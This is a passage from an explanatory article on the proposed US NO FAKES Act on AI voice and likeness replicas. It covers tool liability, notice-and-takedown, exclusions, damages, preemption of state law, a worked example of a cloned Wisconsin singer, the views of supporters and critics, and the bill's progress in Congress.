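- its makers designed it primarily to produce unauthorised replicas of one or more specifically identified people
- it has little commercial use apart from that
- its makers market it for that purpose

If a tool meets none of these conditions, distributing it does not make a company liable for replicas that its customers publish. This would give Suno a strong defence against a federal claim, since people can use its software to make almost any kind of song. But if Suno also hosts users' songs on a public page, it might have to remove an imitation of Elvis Presley after receiving a notice.

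Lovo's product is harder to classify. Lovo allegedly knew that its "Kyle Snow" voice was Paul Lehrman's but never told subscribers. A defendant could argue that the bill's phrase "specifically identified" excludes a clone sold under an invented name. That reading would recreate the loophole Judge Oetken refused to allow under New York law. Lehrman would have a better federal claim over Lovo's advertisements and tutorials, because a replica only needs to be recognisable.

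### Notice and takedown

The bill would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so platforms could not use that section as a defence against the new federal claim in any state. In exchange, platforms that followed a notice procedure would get a safe harbour, or protection from liability. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) compares the procedure to the one for copyright in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

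The performer or an authorised representative sends the platform a notice identifying the replica. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that none of the bill's exclusions applies. The platform must then remove the replica as soon as feasible and tell the person who uploaded it. A platform built mainly on users' uploads must also remove later uploads of the same file, which it would find by comparing digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from each file). The bill does not otherwise require platforms to search for replicas.

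The uploader can respond with a counter-notice, made under penalty of perjury, explaining why the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice needs a handwritten signature witnessed in person by a notary. Unless the person who complained has sued, the platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, but it does not have to. Under the 1998 Act, by contrast, a platform that ignores a valid counter-notice can lose its protection against a claim by the uploader.

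Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a notice or counter-notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the question in good faith counts as knowing. An ordinary uploader therefore risks more by defending a video than by posting it, since the minimum award against an individual for an unauthorised replica is $5,000.

The person complaining can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders the platform to identify the uploader. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue it without a judge's review.

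### Exclusions and damages

The bill's exclusions resemble the exemptions in California's AB 1836, including those for news, satire, parody and biographical works. None of them covers sexually explicit replicas, and a disclaimer is not a defence.

The exclusion for documentaries and biographical works is narrower for music. It does not apply if a film's soundtrack includes a recording in a singer's cloned voice, "except to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. The makers of a film about a dead singer could therefore, without asking his heirs, re-create his face for a scene in which he argues with his manager, but they would need consent or a good First Amendment argument to have the replica sing.

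The committee also added a defence for purely coincidental resemblance to a person who is not publicly known or whose voice or likeness has no commercial value. This would protect a game studio whose invented character happened to look like a stranger.

A successful plaintiff would recover actual damages plus the defendant's profits from the use, or the amount in the table if that is greater.

| Defendant | Minimum for a replica | Minimum for a prohibited tool |
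|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| An online service that did not | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

An online service that made no effort to comply would reach the $750,000 limit after showing a video 150 times. A winning plaintiff would also recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the suit was not brought in good faith.

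### Effect on state law

The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but with large exceptions. It would preserve any state claim over digital replicas that was already available on 2 January 2025, along with state laws on sexually explicit replicas and election deepfakes. Donaldson gives the ELVIS Act as an example of a law that would survive. California's AB 1836 and Illinois's HB 4875 would presumably survive too, since both took effect on 1 January 2025.

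New York's legislature extended its replica rule to sound recordings in December 2025, after the cut-off, so the bill would probably displace that extension. An heir there could use the federal right instead, but would have to renew it, while New York's own right lasts 40 years without renewal.

Because so many state claims would remain, so would the split over Section 230. An heir suing a video site in California could bring the federal claim, but her AB 1836 claim against the site would still fail under *CCBill*.

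### A cloned singer from Wisconsin

Wisconsin's right of publicity ends at death. Suppose a singer domiciled there died in 2022 and left everything to his daughter. His albums are still on streaming services. In August 2027 a fan uses an app that advertises voice clones of famous singers, including him, to make a new song in his voice, then uploads the song to a large video site.

Under current law, the daughter has no publicity claim in Wisconsin and no copyright claim over the voice. To claim false endorsement, she would need evidence that listeners thought she had approved the song.

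If the NO FAKES Act became law on 31 December 2026, it would take effect 180 days later, on 29 June 2027, and the daughter would hold a federal right until 2032 without registering. She could have the site remove the song and any later uploads of the same file. She could also sue the fan for at least $5,000 if he knew nobody had authorised the clone, and the app's maker for at least $25,000, because it advertised clones of named singers without permission. A record company with exclusive rights to distribute her father's recordings could also sue over the song. To keep the right after 2032, she would have to file a renewal, and the albums on sale would count as the use required for renewal.

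The daughter would have to act faster if her father had died in 2010. She would need to register by 27 September 2027 and show that his voice or likeness was in authorised use in 2025 and 2026. The albums should be enough evidence of that use. If she missed the deadline, she would apparently have no federal right. Many heirs of less famous performers may never hear of the deadline.

Regardless of when her father died, the Act would not help her against a human impersonator or someone who printed an old photograph of him on a shirt.

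### Supporters and critics

Coons's main argument is that everyone should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness now that AI can make people appear to say things they never said, as quoted in Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). SAG-AFTRA supported the bill with an open letter that gathered more than 16,000 signatures. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, presents it as protection for creators, and its leaders and artists met 40 members of Congress to urge them to pass the bill, according to its *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Record companies also have a direct interest, because the bill would let them sue over imitations of their artists.

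YouTube and TikTok also support the bill, even though they would have to remove the replicas. TikTok praised it as a clear federal standard. Large platforms already have software for matching uploaded files, so the fingerprint rule would probably cost them less than it would cost a small competitor.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that the bill gives platforms a financial reason to remove lawful material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation makes a similar objection. Mullin (2026) writes in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful speech, and Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship" in *Tell Congress*.

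The bill's exclusions would protect most satire if a case reached a judge, and the sponsors can also point to the penalty for false notices and the counter-notice procedure, which they added in the May 2026 version. The critics are more persuasive about what happens before a case reaches court. A platform that leaves up a disputed parody risks at least $25,000 if a court later decides that it was not a parody, and risks almost nothing by removing it. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not for one that knew it was a replica and reasonably believed it was satire, which is the mistake most likely to affect political speech. Extending the reduction to that belief, and requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice, would answer much of the objection without weakening claims against people who clone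 singers for profit.

NetChoice also complains that the counter-notice procedure is unworkable and that the bill does not create a uniform national standard. The notary requirement seems excessive for someone defending a 20-second joke. The complaint about uniformity is accurate, but it conflicts with the Copyright Office's view that states should be able to offer more protection. Tennessee's senators would also find it hard to support a bill that displaced the ELVIS Act.

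### Progress in Congress

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, but some members had reservations. Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free speech concerns at the meeting, and Cruz questioned whether the bill protects AI parody well enough, according to Complete Music Update (2026). Alex Padilla, a Democrat, thought the bill had improved but wanted its duties better tailored to different businesses, including streaming services and video game developers.

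On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and one of the bill's leading sponsors, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. This procedure avoids a formal vote but lets a single senator block a bill. Cruz objected. He asked whether the bill might apply to AI images of the kind President Trump shares online, or to satire from sites such as The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

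The satire exclusion would cover The Onion's jokes fairly easily, but it would apply less easily to some political videos, such as a realistic clip of a rival confessing to a crime with no sign that it is a joke. The exclusion covers only "bona fide" satire that is "consistent with the public interest", and judges would have to decide what those words mean. Cruz told Blackburn that he was willing to work with her on the bill.

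The bill has not become law. Cruz's objection blocked only the shortcut, so the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote. The House would also have to pass the bill, and its Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion version by late June. James (2026) suggests in a lobbying firm's note, *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, that Congress could attach the bill to must-pass year-end legislation, as it did with several copyright and trademark measures in 2020. Blackburn has also tried to include it in a larger package with child safety rules and limits on state AI laws, but Raw Story reports that Cruz told Trump the package could not realistically pass the Senate. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
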